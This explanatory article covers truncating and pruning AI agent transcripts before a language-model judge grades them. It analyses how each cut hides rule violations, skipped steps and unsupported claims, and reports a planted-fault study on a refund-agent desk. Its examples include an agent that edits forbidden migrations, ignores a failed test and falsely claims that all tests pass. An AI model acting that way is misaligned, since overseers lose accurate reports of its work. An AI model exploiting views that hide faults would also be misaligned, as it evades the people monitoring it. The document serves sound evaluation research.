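# Truncating and pruning agent transcripts before language-model judging

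## Agent transcripts and the ways they are shortened for a judge

An AI agent is a language model that works through a task over many turns. It writes reasoning, calls a tool (a shell command, a web search, an edit to a file), reads the tool's output and continues this way until it gives a final reply. The software that runs the agent records all of this in order, and researchers call the record a transcript, log, trajectory or trace interchangeably. Reading thousands of transcripts by hand for every new version of an agent is impractical, so many teams pass them to a second language model, the judge, which reads each transcript and returns a verdict such as success or failure.

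Teams often shorten a transcript before giving it to the judge, by keeping only the beginning or the end, clipping the tool outputs, or removing everything except the agent's actions. The judge's view is the part or rendering of the transcript that it receives. The full log is the view with nothing removed, and it is the baseline for measuring how much accuracy the same judge loses when the transcript is cut.

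### What a transcript holds and what a judge returns

Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* defines a transcript as the complete record of one attempt at a task, including outputs, tool calls, reasoning and intermediate results. It distinguishes the transcript from the outcome, which is the final state of the environment. For example, an agent may end its transcript by saying it has booked a flight, but the outcome is whether the database contains a reservation. A judge that reads only the transcript has to infer the outcome from the tool outputs and the agent's claims, and some cuts leave only the claims.

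*trajectory-judge* (Mohammadi, 2026), which tests judges on simulated customer-support runs, represents a transcript as a goal g, a sequence of steps and a final reply a. Each step is a triple (h, c, o) of the agent's thought h, its tool call c and the observation o that the tool returned. The judge maps a view of the transcript to a verdict. A cut is a rule for dropping parts of the transcript before the judge sees it.

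The simplest verdict is pass or fail. In *AJ-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for judges, the judge reads the instruction and the trajectory, explains why the run succeeds or fails, and ends with TRUE or FALSE. OpenAI's *Trace grading* more broadly describes attaching scores or labels to a trace, and in *Counsel* (2026) the judge writes a critique before it marks whether an error is present. In *Lightweight, Rubric-Guided Trajectory Evaluation for Production AI Agents* (Phan, Wang and colleagues, 2026), the judge reports the steps where the run probably failed, the root cause and a set of rubric scores. Locating a failure means finding its origin step, the step that introduced it, which can come well before the step where the failure shows. Cutting the transcript can remove both the evidence for the failure and the step that the judge ought to name.

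### How long transcripts run, and why teams cut them

*IdeaTrail* (Guo, 2026) provides 1,170 synthetic transcripts of research agents that search the literature and develop ideas or proposals. The median transcript has 110,815 tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one), the longest has 255,865, and 29.7% exceed 128,000. Tool outputs make up 76.5% of the characters and the agent's reasoning 21.4%. The median falls to 73,305 tokens if one counts only the message text and leaves out tool definitions, call arguments and file formatting.

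Desktop tasks take more steps. In *AGENTHORIZON*, Lù, Vattikonda and colleagues (2026) recorded people doing office and design tasks across several applications, with a screenshot at every step. The median recording has 121 steps and the longest has 358.

The most basic reason to shorten a transcript is that it may not fit in the judge's context window, the maximum amount of text that a model can take in at once. In *TRAIL*, Deshpande, Gangal and colleagues (2025) assembled 148 agent traces that averaged about 287,000 tokens for open-web questions and 617,000 for software repairs. Three of the eight models they tried could not take in the software traces. Those traces were raw structured files with a good deal of metadata, and some models already had windows of a million tokens by 2025, so this reason has weakened for judges with the largest windows. It still holds for judges with smaller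 ones. Lù and colleagues, for example, had to merge four consecutive screenshots into one image for open-weight models that could not support the longer input.

Cost is a more constant reason to shorten transcripts. Phan and colleagues point out that a team running a judge in production repeats the judging with each new prompt, tool or model. Using GPT-5-mini as judge on 73 failed runs, they paid $0.42 for one call per shortened log, compared with $2.46 for a rival pipeline that makes several calls per run. The saving comes from both fewer calls and shorter inputs, so it can't be attributed to shortening alone. The opposite approach is to let the judge open the log with tools and choose what to read. Lù and colleagues did this and paid about $0.40 per transcript with GPT-5.5 and $0.66 with Claude Opus 4.7, or roughly $550 and $900 for one pass over their 1,373 items.

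Some judges are small models that read only short inputs. The one in *StopLoss* (2026) is trained to estimate, while the agent is still working, whether the run will fail and should stop. It has to use little enough compute to run repeatedly, and it reads at most 1,600 tokens. Long inputs can also make verdicts less accurate. *Aligning Agents via Planning* (2026) reports a sharp drop in accuracy above 32,000 tokens, so a team may shorten transcripts to improve the judgments as well as to reduce their cost.

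However, Phan and colleagues themselves warn that aggressive truncation can break the causal chain that a diagnosis depends on. *Yet Even Less Is Even Better For Agentic, Reasoning, and Coding LLMs* (2026) describes the same problem with naively splitting a log into chunks, which separates actions from their observations. Its remedy is to split the log only at safe points, analyse the batches with some memory carried between them, and combine the results. This keeps the material, though no single call reads all of it.

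### The cuts

Some methods shorten a transcript by position. A head-only cut keeps the beginning up to a token limit and drops the rest. A tail-only cut keeps the end and drops everything before it, including the task text unless someone adds it back. A head-and-tail cut divides the limit between the two ends and removes the middle.

Head, tail, and head-and-tail truncation are older than agents. *How to Fine-Tune BERT for Text Classification?* (2019) compared keeping the first 510 tokens, the last 510, or the first 128 plus the last 382 of articles too long for BERT, a language model with a limit of 512 tokens. Head-and-tail truncation did best on both datasets, and the rationale was that an article usually has its key information at the beginning and the end. Agent transcripts aren't edited to follow that pattern. They begin with the task and end with the agent's own account of its work,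 but the decisive tool output can fall anywhere in between.

A sliding window also selects steps by position, but it moves forward as the judge scores each step in turn. Each time, the judge receives the most recent steps that fit. *Can Failed Trajectories Reveal Where Agents Go Wrong?* (2026) uses a sliding window with a budget of 8,192 tokens. When the input exceeds the budget, the method drops the oldest steps one at a time but always keeps the task description and the step being scored.

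Other cuts remove text by type. Output removal drops every observation o and keeps the thoughts and calls. An actions-only view also drops the reasoning, leaving the task and the tool calls. An outcome-only view is the smallest and keeps only the pair (g, a), the task and the final reply. The name is slightly misleading because the view does not contain the outcome in Anthropic's sense. Mohammadi states explicitly that it holds the request and the reply, not the end state.

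Output clipping belongs to both families because it targets one kind of text, tool outputs, and shortens each by position. It keeps the start, the end or some of both, up to a fixed length.

Builders combine these methods freely. *StopLoss* takes a window of up to three recent steps and clips each action to 700 characters and each observation to 900. If the result is still too long, it removes text from the middle and marks the gap. Without the mark, a judge may mistake a missing step for something the agent failed to do. Mohammadi addresses the same risk by instructing the outcome-only judge that unseen steps are not evidence of a failure.

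Phan and colleagues shorten transcripts more selectively. They label each step's output as ok, warning or error by fixed rules, guarantee error outputs the largest minimum length, and shorten the longest ok outputs first until the log fits. Within a shortened output, they keep the passages most relevant to the task and the step. This protects evidence only when the problem is visible in the output text. The rules on their own flagged something in 56.8% of 44 failed runs from one multi-agent dataset and in 31.0% of 29 failed retail-service runs, which means many failed runs contained no output that looked like an error. A forbidden action that succeeds, for instance, usually returns an ordinary success message.

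### A worked example

Suppose a coding agent takes 40 steps and its log has 100,000 tokens: 3,000 of task text, 12,000 of the agent's own text and calls, and 85,000 of tool output. If the agent's tokens and the tool output are spread evenly, each step has 300 tokens from the agent and 2,125 of tool output, or 2,425 in all. The judge can read 32,000 tokens.

At step 3 the agent opens a file of project rules, and a line near the top forbids editing migrations (scripts that change the structure of a database). At step 9 it edits a migration. At step 22 it runs the tests, and the last lines of a long output report a failure. The agent mentions neither the rule nor the failure, moves on to other files and never runs the tests again. At step 40 it claims that all tests pass.

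That makes three errors, and a judge needs evidence from more than one place to establish each. For the broken rule, it needs the rule's text in step 3's output and the edit in step 9's call. For the ignored failure, it needs the end of step 22's output and the steps that follow. For the false claim, it needs step 22's output, the final reply, and enough of the log in between to know that no later test run passed.

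A head-only cut uses 3,000 tokens for the task and has 29,000 left, enough for about the first 12 steps. A tail-only cut uses all 32,000 tokens for steps and keeps about the last 13. Clipping each output to 400 tokens leaves 40 × 400 = 16,000 tokens of output plus 15,000 for everything else, a total of 31,000.

| View | What remains | Tokens | Rule broken | Failure ignored | False claim |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
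| Full log | Everything | 100,000 (too long) | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Head-only | Task, steps 1 to 12 | 32,000 | Yes | No | No |
| Tail-only | Steps 28 to 40, no task | 32,000 | No | No | No |
| Head-and-tail, 16,000 each | Task, steps 1 to 5 and 35 to 40 | 32,000 | No | No | No |
| Sliding window, at step 40 | Task, steps 30 to 40 | 29,675 | No | No | No |
| Output clipping, first 400 tokens | Task, all agent text and calls, start of each output | 31,000 | Yes | No | No |
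| Output clipping, last 400 tokens | Task, all agent text and calls, end of each output | 31,000 | No | Yes | Yes |
| Output removal | Task, all agent text and calls | 15,000 | No | No | No |
| Actions-only | Task, all calls | Under 15,000 | No | No | No |
| Outcome-only | Task, final reply | About 3,300 | No | No | No |

The tail-only judge can notice that the last 13 steps contain no test run, which is grounds for suspicion, but it cannot rule out that the tests passed at step 20. With outputs removed, the judge can follow the whole run and read the edit, the test command and the claim, but it lacks the two pieces of text needed to identify the errors. If the user had written the rule about migrations in the task itself, output removal and the actions-only view would each have kept enough to establish the breach, at less than half the budget.

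The errors a judge can establish from clipped outputs depend on which end of each output is kept. Keeping the first 200 and the last 200 tokens of each output uses the same 31,000 tokens and would let the judge establish all three errors, provided that the rule and the test failure both fall within the kept tokens. This result is specific to the example, because a failure reported halfway through a long output would still be lost.

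The sliding window does badly in the table because its row shows only the last verdict. The same judge does better when called after every step. At step 9 the whole run so far still fits in the window, so the judge can see the broken rule, and from step 23 to step 32 the window contains both the test failure and the agent's neglect of it. The failure drops out at step 33, and by step 40 the window contains nothing that contradicts the claim. The 40 calls total about 1.05 million input tokens, ten times the full log, so this kind of window shortens each call but increases the total input.

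Forty steps is an ordinary length for an agent transcript. In *Interpreting Coding Agents Through Their Behavioral Trajectories*, Badertdinov and Golubev (2026) counted tool calls on 110 shared Python tasks. Under the same harness, the software that connects a model to its tools, the averages ranged from 12.8 for GPT-5.6 Sol to 47.6 for Claude Opus 5.

The tool outputs are less typical. *TurnCost* (2026) studied coding agents under four pairings of model and harness, and found median output lengths of 118 to 286 tokens and median run lengths of 60 to 134 turns. A 400-token clip would leave most of those outputs untouched. It would shorten the long ones, which can easily include a full test run. The ninetieth percentile was between 749 and 1,258 tokens. The largest single outputs ranged from 12,854 to 33,494 tokens, so one near the start of a log could fill most or all of a 32,000-token head-only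 view.

Tool output is not always the largest part of a transcript. In the code-search runs of *SHERLOC* (2026), the model's reasoning averaged 19,500 tokens and its tool outputs averaged 9,000. Dropping the reasoning from those transcripts would save about twice as many tokens as dropping the tool outputs.

### How studies measure the loss

To measure how shortening a transcript affects a judge's accuracy, a study needs transcripts whose correct verdicts are already known from human reviewers, a programmatic check, or faults the researchers planted. It should also vary only what the judge sees. Mohammadi notes that the outcome-only and step-by-step judges in the main comparison had different instructions as well as different views of the transcript, so the gap between their results reflects both, and another experiment is needed to separate their effects.

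Recall is the share of faulty runs that the judge flags as faulty. The false-alarm rate is the share of correct runs that it flags as faulty. Balanced accuracy is the average of the judge's accuracy on successful runs and its accuracy on failed runs, so a judge that always gives the same verdict scores 50% whatever the proportion of successful runs. Cohen's kappa measures how much two raters, such as a judge and a human, agree beyond what chance would produce. It equals (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e), where p_o is the observed share of agreement and p_e is the share expected if both gave verdicts independently at their usual rates.

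A judge can look good on one measure and poor on another. If 90 of 100 runs succeeded and a judge answers "success" every time, it agrees with the correct verdicts 90% of the time, but its balanced accuracy is 50%, and its kappa and its recall on faulty runs are both zero.

Recall alone can make random flagging look like partial detection. Mohammadi's design addresses this by planting each fault in a copy of a correct run, its clean parent, and having the judge give a verdict on both. Paired discrimination is the share of faulty runs that the judge flags minus the share of their clean parents that it flags. A judge that flags half of all runs at random has a recall of 50% but an expected paired discrimination of zero.

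## What a cut makes impossible to detect

A cut can make a fault undetectable to any judge, however capable. A cut is a function g that maps a transcript τ to a view g(τ). If a tester plants a fault in a clean parent transcript τ₀ to make a faulty transcript τ, and the fault lies entirely in text that g removes, then g(τ) = g(τ₀). The judge receives the same input for both transcripts, so it flags both with the same probability, and its expected paired discrimination is zero.

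Mohammadi makes this argument for the outcome-only view, but it holds for any cut. In the 40-step example, the tail-only cut keeps steps 28 to 40. A clean parent in which the agent leaves the migration alone at step 9 and does everything else the same would have identical last 13 steps, so no judge could tell from them which run broke the rule. A larger model, a better prompt or a majority vote over several verdicts won't help, because the verdict would still depend only on those steps.

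### What the argument assumes

The argument holds only if the judge has no other information about the run and gets the same instructions for both runs. It doesn't apply to a judge that can query the customer database, or reopen the log with tools as in Lù and colleagues' setup.

A cut makes a fault impossible to detect only if the faulty and clean transcripts look identical afterward, and some cuts leave small differences. A marker that gives the number of omitted tokens will differ if the fault changed the length of the omitted text. Phan and colleagues' method sets the length of each output partly by the length and status of the others, so an extra error message at one step can shorten the output of another. A summary written by a model that has read the full log can mention the fault outright. These differences help a judge only to the extent that they occur more often in faulty runs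 than in clean ones.

The result concerns averages, since a judge that samples its verdict may flag one run of an identical pair and pass the other by chance. Serving software can introduce some randomness even with sampling switched off, as in one of Mohammadi's configurations, where the verdict differed on 1 of 200 identical pairs.

Planted faults produce views identical to clean ones more easily than natural faults do. Mohammadi's injector edits one step and keeps the original reply, so a run that refunds too much still ends with a message stating the correct amount. When a live agent handled the same kind of request, all 20 of its refund replies stated the amount it had refunded. A real mistake often changes what the agent writes afterwards, and the change may survive the cut. Measuring the loss then requires comparing the distribution of faulty views with that of clean ones.

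### The best accuracy a view allows

Let P(v) be the probability that a clean run produces the view v, and Q(v) the probability that a faulty run does. The total variation distance between them is

TV(P, Q) = ½ Σ |P(v) − Q(v)|,

summed over all views. It is 0 when clean and faulty runs produce the same views equally often, and 1 when they have no view in common.

Suppose a judge flags view v with probability J(v). Its recall is Σ Q(v)J(v) and its false-alarm rate is Σ P(v)J(v), so the difference between them is Σ J(v)(Q(v) − P(v)). This difference is largest, and equals TV(P, Q), when the judge always flags views that are more common among faulty runs and never flags the others. Tulsiani (2025), in *Information and Coding Theory*, proves the equivalent statement that the smallest possible sum of the false-alarm rate and the miss rate is 1 − TV(P, Q). Han (2021), in *Lecture 3*, calls this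 result Le Cam's first lemma.

Recall minus the false-alarm rate is also known as Youden's J, and Collot, Fraser and colleagues (2025), in *Balanced Accuracy*, point out that balanced accuracy is just (1 + Youden's J)/2. Therefore

best balanced accuracy = ½ (1 + TV(P, Q)).

As an example, take a refund agent that must check eligibility before paying. Some clean runs end with a message that a colleague will follow up, because an approval is pending. Some faulty runs end with the same message although no approval was needed, and the log does not record which requests needed one. The runs divide as follows:

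| Content of the run | Share of clean runs | Share of faulty runs |
|---|---|---|
| Check made, request resolved | 0.9 | 0 |
| Check made, reply defers to a colleague | 0.1 | 0.4 |
| Check skipped, request resolved | 0 | 0.6 |

On the full log the distance is ½(0.9 + 0.3 + 0.6) = 0.9, and the best possible balanced accuracy is 0.95. A perfect score is impossible because the full log lacks information about approvals. The outcome-only view merges the two kinds of run that resolve the request, which together make up 0.9 of clean runs and 0.6 of faulty ones. The distance falls to ½(0.3 + 0.3) = 0.3, and the best balanced accuracy falls to 0.65. A judge reaches that accuracy by flagging every deferral, which catches 40% of the faulty runs at a false-alarm rate of 10%.

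Merging lowers the accuracy. In the full log, the two kinds of resolved run differ by 0.9 in one direction and 0.6 in the other, and these differences partly cancel when the runs are merged. A cut can merge distinct views but can't separate identical ones, so it can't increase the distance. This is the data-processing inequality. Han's version allows the function to be random, so it also covers cuts that keep a random sample of steps.

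Planted faults give a simpler ceiling. Pair each faulty transcript with its clean parent, and let h be the share of pairs that look identical after the cut. Those pairs contribute zero to paired discrimination, and each remaining pair contributes at most one, so paired discrimination cannot exceed 1 − h. If a cut hides two thirds of the faults, no judge can score above one third.

### Why some judges still improve after a cut

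An ideal judge never gains from a cut, because with the full log it could make the cut itself and return the verdict it would have given on the shorter version. *Beyond Blackwell* (van Rooyen, 2026) gives the general form of this argument, which goes back to the statistician David Blackwell. Adding noise to an observation cannot reduce the lowest achievable expected loss, whatever the loss function. The argument therefore holds when a missed fault is worse than a false alarm, and when the judge has to name a step instead of returning pass or fail.

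The argument depends on the judge being able to act as if it had seen only the shorter text, which a language model may not be able to do. Ninety thousand tokens of irrelevant output can affect its verdict even with instructions to ignore them. Van Rooyen shows that the inequality survives some restrictions on the decision maker, such as a fairness requirement, but leaves computational limits to future work.

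*A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (2020) addresses limits on a reader's computation. An intercepted encrypted message contains the opponent's plans in Shannon's sense of information, since someone with unlimited computation could decipher it. For a reader with limited computation, deciphering the message creates usable information, so the data-processing inequality no longer holds. *Data Checklist* (2024) likewise notes that transforming a model's input adds no new information but can make the existing information easier to use. Shortening a log may also make a decisive line easier to find.

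If a study reports that a judge became more accurate after a cut, the cause must be a limit of that judge or a change in the set-up. The model may handle long inputs badly, the software may have truncated the "full" log without notice, or the prompt may have changed along with the view. Such gains do occur. For example, *TelemetrySuffBench* (Zhu and Pu, 2026) found that four of five models located the origin of a failure at least as accurately without the tool and state fields as with them. A stronger model could make such a gain disappear, but it could not recover a fault that the cut had removed from the view.

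### Why recall flatters a judge with a cut view

Take a set of planted faults, a share h of which leave the view unchanged. Let r be the judge's recall on the other faults, and f the rate at which it flags clean parents. On a hidden fault the judge sees the parent's view, so it flags the fault at rate f. Its overall recall is then

recall = (1 − h)r + hf,

and subtracting f gives

paired discrimination = (1 − h)(r − f).

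If a cut hides two thirds of the faults (h = 2/3), and the judge flags 90% of visible faults (r = 0.9) and 33% of correct runs (f = 0.33), recall is 0.30 + 0.22 = 0.52 and paired discrimination is 0.57/3 = 0.19. The judge appears to catch half the faults, but 0.22 of its recall comes from hidden faults, which it flags as often as it flags correct runs.

A judge's recall can rise even as its verdicts become less useful. In the next table, h is fixed at 2/3 and r at 0.9, and only the false-alarm rate varies.

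| False-alarm rate f | Recall | Paired discrimination | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.65 |
| 0.33 | 0.52 | 0.19 | 0.60 |
| 0.60 | 0.70 | 0.10 | 0.55 |
| 0.90 | 0.90 | 0 | 0.50 |

Recall also understates how much a cut harms detection. Suppose the same model, given the full log, flags 60% of the faults and no clean runs. The cut then lowers recall by 8 points, from 0.60 to 0.52, but lowers paired discrimination by 41 points, from 0.60 to 0.19.

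The recall formula assumes that the judge flags the parents of hidden faults as often as the parents of visible ones, but these rates can differ. Mohammadi's outcome-only judge flagged between 0% and 76% of clean runs, depending on the type of customer request. When the rates differ, the f in the recall formula is the flag rate on the parents of hidden faults, and the f in the discrimination formula is the rate on the parents of visible faults. If a tester planted the hidden faults in runs that the judge flags 60% of the time, recall in the example would rise from 0.52 to 0.70, while paired discrimination would stay at 0.19. The discrimination formula fits Mohammadi's results. The fault changed the reply in 100 of 251 pairs, and discrimination on those pairs was 0.41, so the formula gives 100/251 × 0.41 = 0.163, which matches the overall discrimination.

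Hidden faults also distort comparisons between agents. If a share x of an agent's runs are faulty, the judge flags a share (recall × x) + f(1 − x) of them all, where f is its false-alarm rate. Collot and colleagues use this relation to show that the measured difference between two models' failure rates equals the true difference multiplied by (recall − f). For the judge above, that multiplier is 0.19, so an agent that fails 30% of the time appears only 1.9 percentage points worse than one that fails 20% of the time.

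That calculation assumes that both agents make the same mix of errors. If agent A fails in 10% of runs, always in ways the view shows, the judge flags 0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.33 = 38.7% of its runs. If agent B fails in 20%, always in ways the view hides, the judge flags 33%, so agent B gets the better score despite failing twice as often. More runs would not correct this, because the error comes from the view, not the sample size.

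### Which cuts hide which errors

Whether a fault survives a cut depends on where its evidence lies. The tables below cover eight cases:

- An early or late violation is a forbidden action near the start or end of the run, where the task text contains the rule.
- An omitted step is a required action that the agent never takes, such as a refund without an eligibility check.
- A wrong argument is a value in a tool call that contradicts the task or an earlier output, or that appears in neither.
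- An ignored tool result is an action that goes against what a tool has already reported.
- An unsupported claim is a statement in the final reply that no output backs up.
- An unrequested side effect is an extra action, such as deleting a file, and here it happens midway through the run.
- The origin step is the step a judge has to name when it explains a failure.

"Visible" means the view contains enough to establish the error. "Partly" means it does so only in some runs, or gives grounds for suspicion but no proof. "Hidden" means the cut removed the relevant evidence. The marks assume that the agent's final reply does not admit the error and that nobody adds the task text back to a tail-only view.

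Cuts by position depend mainly on when the error happened:

| Error | Head-only | Tail-only | Head-and-tail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early violation | Visible: rule and action both remain | Hidden: the action comes before the kept part | Visible: rule and action are both in the head |
| Late violation | Hidden: the action comes after the cut | Partly: the action remains without the rule | Visible: the rule is in the head, the action in the tail |
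| Omitted step | Partly: only if the step was due before the cut | Partly: the agent may have taken the step earlier | Partly: the agent may have taken the step in the gap |
| Wrong argument | Partly: early calls only | Partly: late calls only, often without the source of the right value | Partly: the call or the right value may be in the gap |
| Ignored tool result | Partly: only if result and reaction are both early | Partly: only if result and reaction are both late | Partly: the result or the reaction may be in the gap |
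| Unsupported claim | Hidden: the view lacks the reply | Partly: the reply remains, but earlier evidence does not | Partly: the reply remains, but evidence may be in the gap |
| Unrequested side effect in the middle | Hidden: comes after the cut | Hidden: comes before the kept part | Hidden: lies in the gap |
| Origin step | Partly: an early origin remains, but perhaps not the failure it caused | Partly: only if the origin is late | Partly: only if the origin is near either end |

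Cuts by type of text keep or lose the same evidence wherever it occurs, so early and late violations share a row:

| Error | Output clipping | Output removal | Actions-only | Outcome-only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early or late violation | Visible: task and calls remain | Visible: task and calls remain | Visible: task and calls remain | Hidden: no calls remain |
| Omitted step | Visible: the list of calls is complete | Visible: the list of calls is complete | Visible: the list of calls is complete | Hidden: no calls remain |
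| Wrong argument | Partly: the right value may be in clipped text | Partly: shows a conflict with the task, not with an output | Partly: shows a conflict with the task, not with an output | Hidden: no calls remain |
| Ignored tool result | Partly: depends on which end of the output remains | Partly: only if the agent's reasoning repeats the result | Hidden: neither result nor reasoning remains | Hidden: no steps remain |
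| Unsupported claim | Partly: the evidence may be in clipped text | Partly: can check claimed actions, not claimed results | Hidden: the view lacks the reply | Partly: only if the claim conflicts with the request or itself |
| Unrequested side effect in the middle | Visible: the call remains | Visible: the call remains | Visible: the call remains | Hidden: no calls remain |
| Origin step | Partly: unless it depends on clipped text | Partly: only if the agent's words or calls reveal it | Partly: only if a call reveals it | Hidden: there are no steps to name |

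To detect a step the agent skipped, unlike with other errors, the judge has to establish that something did not happen, and for that it needs the complete list of calls. Clipping outputs, or even dropping them all, leaves that list intact. If any steps are cut, though, the judge can't be sure whether the agent skipped the step or the cut removed it. An agent that stops long before finishing is easier to detect, because its reply often leaves the request visibly unresolved, so even a judge that sees only the outcome can notice.

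Some of the "visible" marks depend on how much a call reveals. If a call deletes a named file, the deletion is visible in the call itself. But if a call runs a setup script that deletes the file, the deletion appears only in the script's output, so removing outputs hides it. Removing outputs also hides violations of a rule that appears only in a tool output, as in the migration example.

A cut transcript can be enough to detect a failure but not to find the step where it originated. Zhu and Pu built pairs of faulty runs that fail identically but have different origins, and showed that some cuts leave the judge with identical transcripts. A judge that gives the same answer for both can be right about at most one. More generally, if k different origins are equally likely given what the judge sees, no judge can name the right one more than 1/k of the time. Beyond guessing, a judge can only report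 that the evidence doesn't identify the origin.

A judge can still miss an error marked "visible." Mohammadi's step-checking judge had every step of the run but flagged only 9 of 50 replies that contained an invented promise.

### What to compare the cut judge with

Studies of cuts measure accuracy against three baselines: the same judge's verdict on the full log, a label from human reviewers, or the label of a planted fault. A cut that looks harmless against one baseline can look damaging against another.

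The full-log verdict is the easiest baseline to obtain because it needs no labels, but it is not ground truth. Suppose 100 of 200 runs are faulty. With the full log, the judge flags 80 of the faulty runs and 10 of the clean ones. With the cut log, it flags 70 of the same 80 and no clean runs. The judge is right on 170 runs, or 85%, with either log, so the cut did not change its accuracy. The two sets of verdicts agree on only 180 runs, or 90%, because the cut introduced 10 new misses and corrected 10 false alarms. The agreement figure counts all 20 changes as losses, and it counts the 20 faulty runs missed with both logs as successes.

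Two judges can agree perfectly and both be useless. Mohammadi's smaller judge, an 8-billion-parameter model, flagged 397 of 400 full transcripts, so a judge that read cut transcripts and flagged all of them would agree with it almost every time. Agreement does limit how much a cut can change accuracy, because two judges can differ in accuracy by no more than the share of runs on which their verdicts differ. If they agree on 90% of runs, the cut changed accuracy by at most 10 points, up or down. That may be enough for a team that has already validated its judge on full transcripts and only wants a cheaper substitute.

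Human labels let a study count the errors a judge misses on both the full log and the cut version, in runs from real agents. But the labels contain errors too. If reviewers mislabel 10% of runs at random, and the set has equal numbers of faulty and clean runs, every judge's measured discrimination shrinks to 80% of its true value, so a real gap of 0.20 between the full log and the cut will appear as 0.16. Errors that aren't random are worse. Reviewers who read the same shortened log as the judge will pass runs whose faults the cut hides, and the judge will be scored as correct for passing them too.

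Comparing Cohen's kappa between datasets with different failure rates doesn't show which cut did more damage, because kappa can fall towards zero when one class is rare, even if the judge handles that class well. Collot and colleagues object to using kappa to select judges for this reason, and because it measures consistency between two sources of labels, not accuracy against the truth. Kappa is still a reasonable description of how closely a judge matches people.

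Planted labels are exact because the tester knows which run is faulty, which step introduced the fault and whether the fault survives the cut. They are therefore the only one of the three baselines that gives h directly. But the tester's choice of faults also determines h. Mohammadi planted 50 faults of each of six types, and four of the types leave the reply unchanged, so h is 2/3 for the outcome-only view. A live agent may produce a very different mix. When Mohammadi ran one for 60 episodes, an automatic checker found 13 faulty runs, all of them premature stops, which do change the reply. The checker could not detect two of the six types, so this isn't a reliable estimate of the natural mix either. Planted faults show what a judge can detect from a given view, but estimating how much accuracy a team would lose in production also requires the frequency of each type of error in its own agent's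 runs.

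## Planted faults judged from the request and the final reply

Mohammadi measured what the outcome-only view costs on a simulated customer-support desk where an agent handles refund requests.

### The support desk and its faults

The agent has seven tools. Four look up the customer, the order, the refund policy for an item, and whether the order is eligible. The others issue a refund, escalate the case and reply to the customer. A written procedure tells the agent to use them in that order, to refund exactly the authorised amount or escalate, and to put nothing in the reply that the tool outputs don't support. There are six kinds of request. Two call for a refund, either in full or minus a restocking fee. The other four call for escalation, because the return window has expired, the item is non-refundable, the order belongs to someone else, or the customer has already been refunded.

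The refund tool pays out even if the agent never checked eligibility, as a real payment interface would. If the tool refused, skipping the check would produce an error message and a failed refund, and the study would have no runs in which the agent issues a correct refund without checking eligibility.

A fixed six-step script produces the correct runs without a language model. To plant a fault, a program makes one edit to the script's list of tool calls and replays the list on a fresh copy of the desk, so the tool outputs after the edit are genuine. The final set has 400 runs, with 100 clean runs and 50 for each of six fault types. A fault is silent if the run still ends in the right refund or escalation, and loud if it doesn't. The reply doesn't count towards the outcome, so a correct refund followed by an invented promise is silent. The set has 175 silent faults and 125 loud faults.

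| Fault | What the edit does | Outcome | Reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong tool | Looks up the order again in place of the policy | Silent | Unchanged |
| Invented argument | Requests the policy for an item code that doesn't exist | Silent | Unchanged |
| Skipped check | Refunds the order total without checking eligibility | Silent at full price (25), loud with a restocking fee (25) | Unchanged |
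| Ignored observation | Refunds the order total after the check authorised less | Loud | Unchanged |
| Early stop | Ends before any refund or escalation, with a holding message | Loud | Changed |
| Invented promise | Adds a claim to the reply that nothing in the run supports | Silent | Changed |

Two of the judges use Qwen2.5 14B, an open-weight model with 14 billion parameters. The outcome-only judge decides whether the reply resolves the request, and is instructed to report a fault only if the reply itself gives a reason to. The step-checking judge reads every thought, call and output. It is instructed to check each step against the procedure and to treat a right answer reached the wrong way as a failure.

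### Recall without detection

The outcome-only judge flagged 61.3% of the faulty runs and 33 of the 100 clean ones, and its paired discrimination was +0.163. The step-checking judge flagged 85.7% of the faulty runs and none of the clean ones, for a paired discrimination of +0.829. The outcome-only judge's recall was about 70% of the step-checking judge's, but its paired discrimination was only about 20% of the step-checking judge's.

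| Fault | Outcome-only: recall | Outcome-only: paired | Step-checking: recall | Step-checking: paired |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong tool | 34% | 0 | 100% | +1.00 |
| Invented argument | 34% | 0 | 100% | +1.00 |
| Skipped check | 74% | 0 | 100% | +1.00 |
| Ignored observation | 76% | 0 | 100% | +1.00 |
| Early stop | 100% | +0.66 | 96% | +0.96 |
| Invented promise | 50% | +0.16 | 18% | +0.18 |

The paired figures cover the 251 faults whose clean parent was among the 100 clean runs.

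The faults in the first four rows don't show in the request or the final reply, so the outcome-only judge's recall of 34% to 76% only reflects how often it flags each kind of request. Among clean runs, it flagged 13 of 17 full-price refunds, 10 of 17 refunds with a restocking fee, 10 of 16 orders already refunded, and none of the 50 other escalations. Wrong-tool and invented-argument faults occur in all six kinds of request, and the judge's 34% recall on them is close to its 33% false-alarm rate. Skipped checks and ignored observations occur only where a refund is due, and the judge flags most of those replies whether or not the refund was proper. The 76% recall is therefore not evidence that the judge detects overpayments from the reply.

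Subtracting the overall false-alarm rate from overall recall gives 0.28, which still overstates how well the judge detects faults. The clean runs are spread almost evenly over the six kinds of request, but the faults are not. A third of the 400 runs involve a restocking fee, mainly because ignored-observation faults need one, and the judge often flags correct replies about restocking fees. Comparing each fault with its own parent removes this distortion.

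Separating loud faults from silent ones doesn't remove the problem. The outcome-only judge flagged 84% of loud faults and 45% of silent ones, and the paired figures are +0.393 and +0.048 respectively. The flag rates are what one might expect from a judge that catches serious errors but misses procedural slips. However, 55 of its 105 flags on loud faults were on runs whose reply was identical to the parent's. All of its discrimination on loud faults comes from early stops, where the agent replies only that it is looking into the matter. The judge also flagged 17 of the 50 parents of those runs.

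The recall figures are also unstable. Mohammadi repeated the outcome-only test two months later with the same weights and prompt but a newer version of the serving software. Recall on the four unchanged-reply types fell to between 20% and 26%, and the number of flagged clean runs fell from 33 to 23. Discrimination on those four types was zero both times.

In production, usually fewer than three runs in four are faulty. If 5% of runs were faulty, only about 9% of the outcome-only judge's flags would be correct. The step-checking judge raised no false alarms on the 100 clean runs, but that is too few runs to rule out a false-alarm rate of 3.6%, and at that rate 55% of its flags would be correct.

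### What the steps reveal, and the promises they don't

When shown the agent's steps, the same 14B model flagged all 200 faults that left the reply unchanged. In all 209 cases where it detected a fault in a step the agent had taken, it named the right step. It was less good at identifying the type of error, which it got wrong in 74 of its 257 detections.

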